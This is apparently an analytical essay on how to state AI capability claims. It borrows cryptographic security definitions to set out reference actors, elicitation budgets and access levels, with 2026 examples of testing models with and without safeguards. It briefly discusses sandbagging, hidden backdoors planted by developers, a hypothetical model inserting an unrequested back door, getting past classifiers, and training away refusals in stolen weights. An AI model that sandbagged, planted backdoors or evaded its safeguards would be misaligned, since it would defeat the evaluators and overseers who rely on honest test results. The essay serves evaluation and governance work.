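A maximum over all programs includes programs that nobody could write. The clearest case is the hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length that serves as its fingerprint. People often sign a contract's fingerprint instead of the contract itself. If a fraudster finds two contracts with the same fingerprint (a collision), a signature on one is also valid for the other.

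There are more possible files than fingerprints, so collisions must exist. There is therefore a very short program that contains two colliding files and prints them. If "secure" meant that no fast program outputs a collision, no hash function could be secure, the same problem Maisy's safe posed. According to the blog post *A footnote on collision-resistance*, calling the hash function SHA-512 collision-resistant means that, so far as we know, no human being knows such a program.

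Theorists traditionally avoided the problem by defining security for a large family of hash functions, from which someone draws one at random after the attacker's program is fixed. A program with a collision for one function built in is then useless against nearly all the others. Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, objects that this misdescribes practice. People who study SHA-1 want a collision in that one function, which the US standards agency NIST published without ever claiming to have drawn it at random.

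Rogaway proposes restating security theorems. A typical one has the form "if an attack on the contract-signing system exists, then a program that finds collisions exists". Such a theorem is worthless because its second half is always true. He replaces it with "if you know an attack on the signing system, then you know a program that finds collisions". The proof must then give a recipe, called a reduction, for turning the attack into the collision-finding program.

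The recipe for signatures is to run the forger, supply the signatures it asks for, and keep a list of the fingerprints signed. Suppose the forger produces a signature on a new contract. If that contract's fingerprint is already on the list, the new contract and the earlier one with the same fingerprint are a collision. Otherwise, the forger has broken the underlying signature method by signing a fingerprint that nobody signed for it. If the forger succeeds 10% of the time, at least one of these two things must happen at least 5% of the time.

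In a stronger version, Rogaway requires only that someone have an effective means of attack, such as a sealed device that they can run but not open. The recipe above still works, because it uses only the forger's outputs. People who use a model through a chat window have a means of attack in the same sense.

His approach ties security to what people can do now. If nobody learns to find collisions for a hundred years, the signatures are safe for that long, even though a program that prints a collision existed all along.

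### Free precomputation

A dispute in 2012 showed that the problem affects ciphers as well as hash functions. It began with HMAC, a widely used method of tagging messages so that the recipient can tell whether anyone has altered them. Mihir Bellare had published a proof of HMAC's security in 2006. At one step, the proof uses an attacker that has the two messages most likely to collide built into it. Such a pair exists, but nobody has a feasible way to find it.

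In *Non-uniformity*, a talk about his work with Alfred Menezes, Koblitz (2012) recalls that the two called this step a flaw. Bellare answered that concrete security is inherently "non-uniform", meaning that an attack may include helpful information without counting the work needed to find it. Other leading theorists agreed that the step was standard.

Koblitz and Menezes then applied Bellare's rule to the rest of his paper. To estimate the theorem's practical guarantee, Bellare had assumed that the best attack on the function at HMAC's core was trying keys. That is plausible if attackers have to find their attacks, but not if an attack counts however hard it is to find. Koblitz illustrates this with a monkey that picks the winners of football games at random. It is right half the time on average, but its best season, chosen afterwards, can look impressive. Similarly, among the vast number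 of simple statistical tests of the function's output, some happen to do better than guessing. The best of them has an advantage of about 2⁻⁶⁴ against a 128-bit key, whereas trying one key gives 2⁻¹²⁸. Once attackers who use such tests count, Bellare's theorem guarantees nothing beyond about 2²⁸ queries for HMAC with SHA-1, where he had claimed 2⁶⁰.

The proof assumed that attackers get information without effort, but the practical conclusion assumed that they have to work for it. Lewis warned against this kind of switch in the middle of an argument. Testers who try thousands of prompts on the same hundred questions and report the best score can get a high result by chance.

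The dispute prompted Bernstein and Lange to look for attacks with a high chance of success. One target was P-256, a standard system for digital signatures and key agreement. The usual attack on it takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. It follows long pseudorandom paths through a huge set of points until two paths meet, which reveals the secret key. Bernstein and Lange let the attacker start with a table of precomputed path endpoints. A new path then only has to meet one of the old ones, and finding a key takes about 2⁸⁶ steps. Preparing the table takes about 2¹⁷⁰ steps.

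The usual definitions count the attack's 2⁸⁶ steps but not the 2¹⁷⁰ steps needed to build the table, so they give P-256 a security level of about 86 bits instead of 128. Bernstein and Lange stress that this puts nobody in danger. They estimate that a data centre drawing 65 megawatts could perform 2⁸⁷ very simple operations a year. Even if each step took only one such operation, building the table at that rate would take about 10²⁵ years.

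The definition is still flawed when the work of building the table is spread over many victims. With 2⁴⁰ targets, about a trillion, the table still takes 2¹³⁰ steps per target, more than attacking each one separately without it. Overestimating the attacker can also make a user less secure. Bernstein and Lange describe a user who has to balance two settings of a signature system within a fixed amount of computation. A user who believes the figures that ignore precomputation will strengthen the setting that was already adequate, have to weaken the other to stay within the limit, and end up less secure.

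In 1994 Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway counted only an attack's running time. Under that definition, a program could contain a table of all 2¹²⁸ AES keys and look up the right one. They later tried to fix this by also counting the program's length, which rules out the giant table but not a smaller one that took enormous effort to compute.

Bernstein and Lange recommend two further changes. The first is to measure an attack by the chip area it uses multiplied by its running time, so that large tables count heavily against it. The second is to require that a small program B, whose area-time product is also limited, be able to print the attack program A. The limit on B's size stops it from containing a copy of A, and the limit on its area-time product restricts the work of finding A. The area-time limit on B corresponds closely to a search budget, and the one on A to a running budget.

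Koblitz and Menezes (2013), in *Another look at non-uniformity*, argue that practical security proofs shouldn't use the non-uniform model. Koblitz says that the free information is a poor model of real precomputation and instead models "magic". He prefers the classical idea of an algorithm, a fixed set of instructions that works for inputs of every size. Bernstein and Lange agree that the model has this fault but reject his remedy, because people want to know how secure the specific systems they use are, such as AES and P-256, rather than infinite families of similar systems. Bernstein and Lange's own remedy suits AI better, since a capability claim is also about one particular model.

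This way of bounding an attacker needs a change for AI, however. Bernstein and Lange mention the objection that people working together have already produced many gigabytes of software, so real attackers may not be limited to small programs. The objection is much stronger for AI, because a model's weights are the result of an enormous computation, and anyone who downloads them gets that result with almost no work. Copying a working prompt from a forum likewise saves the work of finding it. A capability claim should therefore count the work that people would still have to do, but not work that others have done and handed over.

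### From the attack game to a capability claim

The elements of the game correspond to the parts of a capability claim, with some differences:

| Cryptography | Capability claim | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Attack program | Elicitation method | A person may steer the method at every step |
| Running time t and queries q | Running budget | Usually in tokens, attempts or money |
| Cost of finding the attack | Search budget | The usual cryptographic definitions omit it |
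| Type of attack, such as chosen-plaintext | Access level | Someone with the weights can also change the model |
| Attacker knows the design | User knows how the safeguards work | Developers may try to keep this secret |
| Forbidden request in the game | Methods that the claim rules out | People must agree on the list |
| Advantage ε | Score above the guessing level | Many tasks have no clear guessing level |
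| Security level, such as 2¹²⁸ steps | Smallest budget that reaches a required score | Comes from experiments, not from counting keys |
| Reduction to a well-studied problem | No established counterpart | Testers have to examine each model and task |

The last row is the most serious gap. Reductions let cryptographers concentrate their efforts. Bernstein and Lange give the example of AES-CBC-MAC, which uses AES to tag messages. Suppose an attacker with 2¹⁰⁰ operations and 2⁵⁰ blocks of text has an advantage of at most 2⁻²¹ against AES. A theorem adds about 2⁻²⁷ for the tagging method, so the same attacker has an advantage below 2⁻²⁰ against the whole system. Hundreds of other systems use AES, and experts couldn't study each one intensively, so they study AES and use theorems to extend the result to the systems built on it.

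Nobody has a comparable theorem for AI, such as a proof that anyone who could get a certain model to write working attack code could also factor huge numbers. A claim that a model cannot do something rests on testers having tried and failed to make it do so, and the next model needs new tests.

But cryptography also relies on failed attempts, as evidence for the assumptions behind its proofs. Koblitz and Menezes point out in *Intractable Problems in Cryptography* that nobody can prove the security of a public-key system, one in which anyone can encrypt but only the key's owner can decrypt, without assuming that some problem is hard. An unconditional proof would settle P ≠ NP, a famous open question in mathematics. The conjecture about AES likewise rests on extensive study by experts, who have found no serious weakness in it.

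Experts who fail to break an assumption sometimes succeed later. A 1996 proof of HMAC's security assumed that collisions were hard to find. Koblitz recounts that the proof lost its value as a practical guarantee in 2005, when Xiaoyun Wang showed how to find collisions for the hash function MD5. The theorem was still correct, but one of its assumptions no longer held.

Failed attempts are also evidence only about the kinds of attack that people have tried. RSA-3072, whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, has survived long study by people who included precomputation in an attack's total computation. Bernstein and Lange note that few had studied attacks on it with precomputation left out of that total. Their own attack of that kind was already considerably faster than an earlier one, and they expected further improvements. Likewise, a month of failed prompting is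 weak evidence about what fine-tuning would achieve.

Cryptography and AI testing both rely on failed attempts, so it is too simple to contrast proof in one with testing in the other. But cryptographers have put far more effort into a few fixed targets, and their reductions let many systems benefit from that effort. A new AI model may go on sale after a small number of people have tested it for a few weeks.

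AI claims are also harder to quantify because people searching for a better prompt or harness can learn from earlier attempts. The calculation for AES works because every key is equally likely and a wrong guess gives the attacker almost no information about the right one. But a developer who changes a harness and sees the success rate rise from 60% to 68% learns where to look next, and experience with one model often helps with another. The number of possible prompts is therefore almost no help in estimating whether a skilled person will find a good one, or how long it will take.

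A model may sometimes have behaviour that only the person who trained it can find. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a developer can hide behaviour in a model so that no efficient tester finds it by querying the model.

Finally, the game does not account for the attacker's skill. A program that only a brilliant mathematician could write counts the same as one that a student could write in an evening, if both stay within t and q. This suits a cipher that has to withstand everybody, but not a claim about what particular people will get out of a model.

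## Choosing whose effort the claim is about

The reference actor is the person or group, real or assumed, whose access and budget a capability claim covers. Choosing one fills in several blanks in the formula at once. For example, the claim might be that a model can't find a way past a company's login page. If the reference actor is a teenager with a monthly subscription, the access level is a chat window, the search budget is a few evenings, and the running budget is whatever the subscription allows. If it is a gang that has sold stolen passwords for years, the claim has to hold even when the gang writes its own harness, pays for thousands of attempts through the API and can recognise a working attack.

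Testers who choose the access level and the budget separately can end up with a combination that hardly anyone has, such as a million dollars but only a chat window, or the full weights but only one afternoon to work with them. The resulting score may be accurate but useful to few people.

### From a lone novice to a state

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, covers how developers can stop thieves from copying their models. After consulting experts, RAND's team sorted hacking operations into five "operational capacity" categories, from OC1 for amateurs to OC5 for the top-priority operations of the most capable states. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions and applies them to the theft of research ideas.

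The people, time and money for OC1 to OC5 in this table come from those definitions. The novice, the working days and the computing are illustrative additions. They are based on the assumptions that "several" means four, a month has 20 working days, and renting one AI chip costs $2 an hour.

| Actor | People | Time | Working days in total | Money, up to | Chip-hours if all the money went on computing |
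|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | One, with no relevant training | A weekend | 2 | $100 | 50 |
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | 4 | $1,000 | 500 |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | 20 | $10,000 | 5,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | 800 | $1 million | 500,000 |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | 24,000 | $10 million | 5 million |
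| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | 960,000 | $1 billion | 500 million |

RAND's lowest category assumes some professional expertise in information security, so a complete beginner falls below the scale. From OC1 upwards, the budget rises by a factor of 10, then 100, then 10, then 100. Because these gaps are so large, showing that a model is useless to a professional with $10,000 does not show that it is useless to a small firm with $200,000. RAND describes the categories as thresholds along a continuum, each including the capacities of those below it.

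Dividing the money by the labour gives OC3 about $1,250 per person per working day but, oddly, gives OC4 only about $420, or $100,000 per person for the year. That would barely pay experienced staff, let alone buy their equipment, so the figure makes more sense for an agency that already has its tools and infrastructure. RAND's team warns that such actors pay much less for one more attack than it would cost from scratch, so the price of that attack understates what they can do. Similarly, a state laboratory with idle chips and a harness left over from the last model can run elicitation on a new model for very little money.

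An actor's total also has to cover both budgets in a capability claim. An OC2 professional might spend $7,000 building a harness and $3,000 on 1,000 attempts at $3 each, or skip the harness and pay for over 3,000 attempts. RAND had no reason to separate the two budgets, because a thief needs to get the weights out only once.

RAND's definitions also describe the skills of hackers and spies, but getting a model to help with a biological virus takes different skills. AISI points out that people need to know the subject both to write effective prompts and to assess the answers. A retired virologist with $1,000 would rank at the bottom of RAND's scale, yet she would notice a mistake in a laboratory protocol that a ten-person hacking gang would miss. Developers therefore need a different scale for each kind of task, with skill in the subject and skill at elicitation listed separately.

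Access and budget usually rise together, but insiders in OC3 are an exception. An insider, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, has far less money than the criminal gangs in the same category but can already reach sensitive systems. RAND's team grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment. They are still different actors in a capability claim, since the gang may have 800 working days and an API account, while the insider has a few evenings and a copy of the model without its safeguards.

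An outsider's access depends partly on how well the developer guards the weights. RAND matched each category with a security level, so a developer at Security Level 2 can probably stop most OC2 operations but should not count on stopping OC3. In April 2026, Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its rules for severe risks, the *Frontier Safety Framework*. According to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company raised its security standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. If a model has only that protection, a claim about a hostile intelligence service should assume that the service has the weights.

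An actor at OC5, the highest level, could afford to train its own model, so a claim based on its success with somebody else's model would reveal little about what that model contributed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported $5.6 million in computing costs for the final training run of its V3 model. That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million, which an OC5 actor could also afford.

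### Testers as stand-ins

Developers can't ask real criminals to test a model, so they use a red team, a group of testers who play the attackers. In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Joshua Clymer examines when this works. He first separates two aims that testers often pursue with the same methods.

Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what people could achieve by prompting a model, fine-tuning it or building a harness around it. A claim about what people can get out of a model needs only this bound. Generalization-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what the model might do because something in deployment triggers dangerous behaviour that did not appear in tests. For example, a model asked to repair a login page might plant a back door that nobody asked for. To rule that out, developers have to consider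 whether the model deliberately does badly in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. A reference actor's budget doesn't bound this risk, because no user is trying to obtain the back door.

For that bound to hold, Clymer argues, the red team must be at least as capable as the people it stands in for, so assessing the red team means comparing the two groups' labour and skills. He imagines 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who act alone. The contractors probably outnumber all such terrorists, and each is likely to be more skilled. If the contractors can't get a model to help with an attack, the terrorists presumably can't either.

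Labour is much easier to compare than skill. A hundred contractors with similar training may all overlook an idea that occurs to one eccentric chemist. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, sets a goal of making the company's red team better at finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. These programmes pay outsiders to report flaws. Beating them would be good evidence about the team's skill at jailbreaking, though people who report flaws for a reward may differ from those who keep quiet and use them.

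Clymer's condition also supports only claims that people *cannot* do something. If expert testers fail, novices will probably fail too, but if the experts succeed, the novices may still fail. Someone who wants to claim that novices *can* do it needs testers who are no more capable than novices.

Some groups are too large for any stand-in. Clymer writes that a developer probably can't find one for "the entirety of the ML research community", which has far more people than any red team and keeps inventing harnesses and training methods after the team has finished. A model with public weights may therefore become much more dangerous even if its weights stay the same.

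The red team doesn't have to outdo the whole community to represent lone terrorists, because both can read the same published research. But this holds only at the time of testing, since a terrorist who downloads the weights next year will have read next year's papers, which the red team couldn't use. Clymer therefore limits the comparison to a deployment in which nothing changes, and suggests that developers forecast improvements and repeat their tests. If a later test gives a worse result, the developer can still restrict a model that has stayed on its servers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

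### What current rules ask for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and developers of the most advanced models can use it to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. An appendix to the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (the Future of Life Institute hosts a copy) covers elicitation. Developers who sign the Code promise "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" and agree to minimise the risk of under-elicitation, which means measuring lower performance than the admissible methods and budget would allow. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation capabilities of the "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario" and the expected use of the model, for instance by giving it an equivalent harness and tools. The European Commission cites this part of the appendix among the provisions that cover models working as agents.

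Developers write the risk scenarios themselves, so they also choose the actor. The Code gives few numbers for the effort. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations and calls for "adequate" computing, staff and engineering support. One tester working for 20 business days matches the labour of an OC2 actor, but it would take 40 testers to match the 800 working days of an OC3 gang in the same time.

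The drafters were much more exact about the effort to expect from thieves. Their glossary defines "non-state external threats" as operations comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, with major infrastructure but no initial access to the target organisation. This matches RAND's definition of OC3 almost word for word, with euros in place of dollars. A signatory therefore knows roughly how much effort its security should withstand, but has to work out for itself how much effort its elicitation should match.

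Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the elicitation reported by eight developers with this appendix. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it notes flexible token limits in hacking tests and pass@5 results in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both details describe the running budget. A reader who wants to know whether the testers' effort matched that of a ten-person gang also needs the search budget.

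Anthropic describes its actors in more detail. Version 3.4 of its policy, effective from 8 July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them. The higher threshold concerns new weapons and a well-resourced team, such as a programme with millions of dollars and support from people who recently earned PhDs at top universities. A model reaches it by enabling the team to do work that would otherwise require one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic says in a footnote that it is focusing on "the sorts of teams that would be realistic for real-world threat actors."

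A third threshold comes close to setting a budget for running the models. Anthropic would treat its AI research as automated if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. Models that could do the same work at 50 times the cost would not meet this condition, but a dramatic acceleration of AI progress could meet the threshold instead.

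| Rule | Actor | Access | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, testing for misuse | Misuse actors in the developer's own risk scenario | Testers get the version with the fewest safeguards, where appropriate | "Adequate" computing; at least 20 business days for most tests |
| EU Code, guarding the weights | Ten experienced cybersecurity professionals | None at the outset | Several months and up to €1 million |
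| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Its products, or stolen weights | Open |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A team with support from recent PhDs | Its products, or stolen or modified weights | Millions of dollars, as an example |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | Anthropic itself | Its own models | Up to five times the cost of its research staff |

The access Anthropic assumes for weapons comes from its recommendations to the whole industry. There, it asks developers to argue that people will not become significantly more dangerous either by using a product or by stealing the weights. These are two different claims because they assume different access levels.

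OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company reported preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation of an advanced model as a lower bound on the model's capability. To claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous, OpenAI therefore also has to estimate how much more capability a particular actor would elicit.

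These choices can matter outside the companies that make them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks of this kind as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. If a company defines its reference actor loosely, regulation that builds on its framework could be loose in the same way.

### A worst-case actor or a realistic one

Testing against a worst-case actor is attractive mainly because one test can cover many people. If a team with OC4's money, skills and access can't get a model to do something, the result also covers everyone with less of all three. The developer doesn't need to know who those people are, and often doesn't. Many of the national security experts whom RAND consulted said that most of the highly resourced state attacks they were aware of had never become public, so an estimate based on public attacks would be too low.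 Weak actors can also use a harness that a strong one has published.

But nearly every model fails the test if the actor is strong enough. A developer who insisted on that standard would have to restrict a harmless model as tightly as a dangerous one, which would needlessly limit legitimate users.

Strong actors may also gain the least from a model. In an invented but plausible example, a model's help raises a novice's chance of breaking into a company from 0% to 15%, a ten-person gang's from 40% to 65%, and an intelligence agency's from 95% to 96%. The agency is the most likely to succeed, but the model adds almost nothing to its chance. The gang gains the most per attempt, though novices may matter more in total because there are so many of them. Anthropic allows for strong actors' existing ability in its threshold for new weapons by comparing the team with one that has only the best AI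 models of 2023.

The developer usually decides what counts as a realistic actor, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to assume that criminals are incompetent. Anthropic's description of a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs is better than the word "realistic" alone because outsiders can dispute it. They could point to a group with more money, or to one with less money and an experienced insider. The description would be better still if it gave a number of people and months, as RAND did for thieves.

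When claiming that people cannot use a model to do something, developers should start with the strongest actor to whom the model would still make a real difference. If a red team with that actor's means fails, the claim covers weaker actors too. If it succeeds, the testers can try progressively weaker actors to find the weakest one who still succeeds, which is much more informative about who might become dangerous than the first result. They can limit money, time and access through the rules of the test, but they can't remove an expert's knowledge, so they have to recruit novices to represent the weakest actors.

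## Fixing the level of access

Two people can both have "API access" to the same model and get very different work out of it. One may be an ordinary customer whose riskier requests are filtered, and the other a contracted tester whose version of the model almost never refuses. So besides naming the reference actor, a capability claim has to describe the actor's access in enough detail for readers to know which elicitation methods were available.

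### From a chat window to the training code

This table runs from the least access to the most:

| Access | Methods it adds | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat product with safeguards | Rewording, follow-up questions, the product's own tools | Anyone with an account |
| API | Own system prompt and sampling settings, own harness, automated attempts | Any paying programmer |
| Output probabilities | Measuring how likely an answer is without waiting for it to appear | Customers of some APIs, some outside testers |
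| Version without refusal training or classifiers | Attempting tasks that the product would block | The developer's staff, selected testers; approved customers may get looser safeguards |
| Fine-tuning service | Further training on the user's examples, on the developer's servers | Customers, for models the developer selects |
| Weights | Any fine-tuning, study of the model's internal workings, unsupervised attempts | The developer, thieves, and everyone if the developer publishes them |
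| Weights, training data and code | Checking what the model has seen, repeating parts of its training | The developer, and everyone for a few fully open research models |

A chat product puts its own instructions, called a system prompt, before whatever the user writes. API customers can usually write their own. OpenAI notes in *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its flagship model of September 2026, that the model's scores come from its research environment or its API, and that ChatGPT may answer slightly differently because its system prompts and tools differ. The API also makes it practical to run 1,000 attempts at a task, which hardly anyone would do by hand in a chat window. At Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, 1,000 attempts of 10,000 output tokens each cost $500 plus the price of the input.

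Testers need fewer attempts if they can see a model's output probabilities. If a model gives the right answer to a question one time in 1,000, a tester who sees only sampled text needs about 1,000 attempts to see it once. A tester with the probabilities can multiply those of the answer's tokens to calculate that rate directly. This works less well for models that reason first, because the answer's probability depends on the reasoning, so the tester has to average over many different chains of reasoning. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that developers have a reason to withhold these probabilities, because outsiders can use them to work out a model's size and design.

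A model "without safeguards" can mean one with its classifiers switched off, or one that hardly ever refuses, which developers call "helpful-only". Classifiers are separate software that monitors the conversation and can block it, so the model may still refuse when they are off. Refusal training changes the weights, so a helpful-only version needs different weights.

With a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples and the developer trains and hosts a copy of the model. The developer can reject the examples or shut the copy down. People who have the weights can fine-tune the model without anyone's permission. They can also read the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes, and the gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would alter the output.

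Access to the training data matters mainly for interpreting a score. OpenAI suspected that Astra had already seen some of the security flaws in ExploitBench, a test of whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in one task the model failed with the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that. OpenAI built a second test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. An outside tester without access to the training data would find it much harder to tell whether a high score came from memory.

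### The same weights in two products

In September 2026, Anthropic released one set of weights under two names. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1, which is for general use and has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which is for vetted users and has looser safeguards in those fields. Only certain US organisations could access Mythos at first, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

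Fable's cyber safeguards work in two stages. A probe reads the model's activations and flags anything related to cybersecurity, then a second model helps decide whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests instead. The classifiers fired consistently in all of Anthropic's tests of cyber capability, so the company concludes that Fable gives no more help with such tasks than Opus 4.8 does, and it reports no separate cyber scores for Fable.

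With the safeguards off, the same weights produced working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) in 245 of 250 trials on an old version of the Firefox browser. The test left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences, so the 98% success rate is not the chance of taking over somebody's computer. "The model can write these exploits" and "Fable adds nothing to Opus 4.8" are both accurate, because the first describes Mythos without safeguards and the second describes a product with them. The second claim would become false if Anthropic loosened the classifiers or somebody got past them, even with the same weights.

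A tester also has to specify any model that may answer in Fable's place. When OpenAI ran Fable 5.1 on a set of health questions, it used answers from Claude Opus 5 wherever Anthropic's service refused, so the resulting 58.1% is a score for the two models combined in that way.

Access can also differ by task within one product. Fable's classifiers allow users to look for flaws in source code but block the same search in compiled programs, a task attackers are more likely to need. Anthropic's Enterprise customers can also use Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1, to scan their code for flaws and get suggested repairs, but they can't use it to give Mythos any task they like.

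OpenAI divides access to Astra more finely. The public version reviews code for security and repairs flaws, but refuses to write exploits that demonstrate them. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes limiting advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, then giving defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk face stricter refusals. The same model thus has at least four access levels for cybersecurity, and one person could move between them without changing the prompt.

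Astra achieved its perfect score on ExploitBench with less restricted access. A note in *Path to Astra* attributes the results there to Daybreak Blue access, "not the default production configuration", while the launch page describes the ExploitBench run as having no production safeguards. If Daybreak Blue keeps some safeguards, these are different access levels. Either way, a ChatGPT subscriber who gave the public version the same tasks should expect refusals.

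Whether a claim should cover the model or the product depends on what the claim is for. A bank worried about fraudsters who subscribe to the product needs a claim about the product. A developer deciding whether a model needs safeguards has to consider the model without them. Otherwise, the developer could argue that the model doesn't need safeguards when it is harmless only because of them.

### Why testers need more access than the people they represent

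A tester standing in for a criminal with a subscription needs more than a subscription, because when a product with safeguards fails at a dangerous task, the tester can't easily tell whether the model was unable to do it or was held back by its safeguards.

OpenAI tested Astra on 60 multiple-choice questions about biological threats, covering matters that people normally learn through laboratory experience. Astra scored 63.33%, or 38 questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal and partial answer as a success, the score rose to 90.00%, or 54 questions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra for OpenAI, leaves refused questions out of its own scores, which would give 38 out of 44, or about 86%. The experts' consensus answers score 80%, so Astra falls below the experts if refusals count as failures and above them under either of the other methods. On OpenAI's three other tests of help for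 novices, counting refusals and partial answers as successes did not move Astra across the threshold.

Testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse makes this guesswork largely unnecessary. It also lets testers spend their time on the task itself, which matters because they may have a week, while criminals may have months and can share what they find. If the testers still fail, an ordinary customer with similar skills and effort would probably fail too. If they succeed, they have shown what the model can do, but they need a second test with the safeguards on to learn what a customer would get.

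Helpful-only versions are imperfect substitutes. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1 for much of its biology testing, and the snapshot still occasionally refused or underperformed. In a test of predicting how mutations change a human protein, the helpful-only version of OpenAI's Astra scored 0.35 and the regular version 0.40, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On a test about coronaviruses, the helpful-only version scored slightly higher, 0.45 against 0.42. Testers who have both versions should use the better result, because capability is the maximum performance a model can reach.

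In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that testers need to see more than a model's answers. At the time, outside testers could usually do little more than send prompts and read replies. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, also use the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box for levels of access. With black-box access, testers see only the model's outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as output probabilities. White-box access gives testers full access to the internals and lets them fine-tune the model.

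The term "black-box" is too broad for a capability claim. Charnock and colleagues use it both for querying a guarded model and for querying a helpful-only model with its classifiers off, and the biology score above could differ by more than 20 points between the two. Their proposal is more useful where it separates access to the model from two other things testers need, time and information about the model.

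### What outside testers got in 2026

METR had 10 business days of API access, with visible reasoning, to test whether Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. That is half the 20 days that the EU's Code of Practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced projects lasting several weeks. This evidence is better than 10 days of prompting would provide, but much of it depends on Anthropic's own measurements.

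SecureBio had broader access to Astra before its release. It tested a regular version, a helpful-only version and two versions with safeguards, and OpenAI switched off the production classifiers for the capability tests. SecureBio could therefore compare the model with versions closer to the product.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined whether overseers could follow Astra's reasoning. It ran four short tests but couldn't complete any in which the model worked as an agent, and OpenAI reports that a lack of time limited the depth of the analysis. The API also didn't return many of the reasoning summaries that AISI intended to use in its cyber tests, and up to 80% were missing on long simulated attacks. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo, another testing organisation, also had little time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, less than a week each.

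Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1 as a product, with its safeguards on. Its staff spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get the model to reproduce exploits for published flaws, and never got a complete working exploit from Fable alone. They reported 11 possible breaches of the safeguards, but Anthropic judged that these involved only requests its policy allows. At eight hours a day, 74 hours is about nine working days, which is more than RAND's lone amateur would spend but less than half of what its capable professional would. The test is therefore little evidence of what a gang with 800 working days could do.

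A test of safeguards also has to use the configuration that customers will get. AISI found a problem with the safeguards of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, before its release in April 2026. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and its own testers had confirmed the fix. But AISI could not properly run tests "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration", according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Outsiders had tested a version close to the product, but they had to rely on OpenAI's statement about the product itself.

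Giving testers more access carries risks for developers. A tester who can fine-tune a model or study its classifiers learns things that would help an attacker, and supervising testers takes employees' time. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks, for example with an API that runs white-box tests without handing over the weights. They would accept black-box access for a minor update but want grey-box access for a large jump in capability and white-box access when a release depends on the results. This is sensible as long as the developer doesn't decide alone which updates are minor.

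### Access that can only grow

A developer can add a classifier to a model on its own servers, close an account or withdraw the model. It can do none of this to a copy of the weights that someone else holds, and the holder can add new methods as researchers publish them.

If someone stole the weights of a model like Fable, the copy would not include its classifiers, which are separate from the weights. The copy would still have its refusal training, though the thief could try to train it away. The best guide to what the thief had gained would be the 245 exploits in 250 trials, rather than the conclusion that Fable adds nothing to Opus 4.8. The claim "cannot, through the API" might still be true of the API, but it would no longer cover the people the bank or ministry was worried about.

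An open release has a known date, so anyone relying on the old claim knows when to stop, but a theft can remain secret for years, or the developer may never notice it.

Whoever gets the weights still faces some obstacles. Running a very large model takes expensive hardware, a thief may not have the developer's harness, and newer models will eventually make the stolen one less valuable. These obstacles can limit the harm but don't return control to the developer, and people can overcome the first two by renting chips and sharing software.

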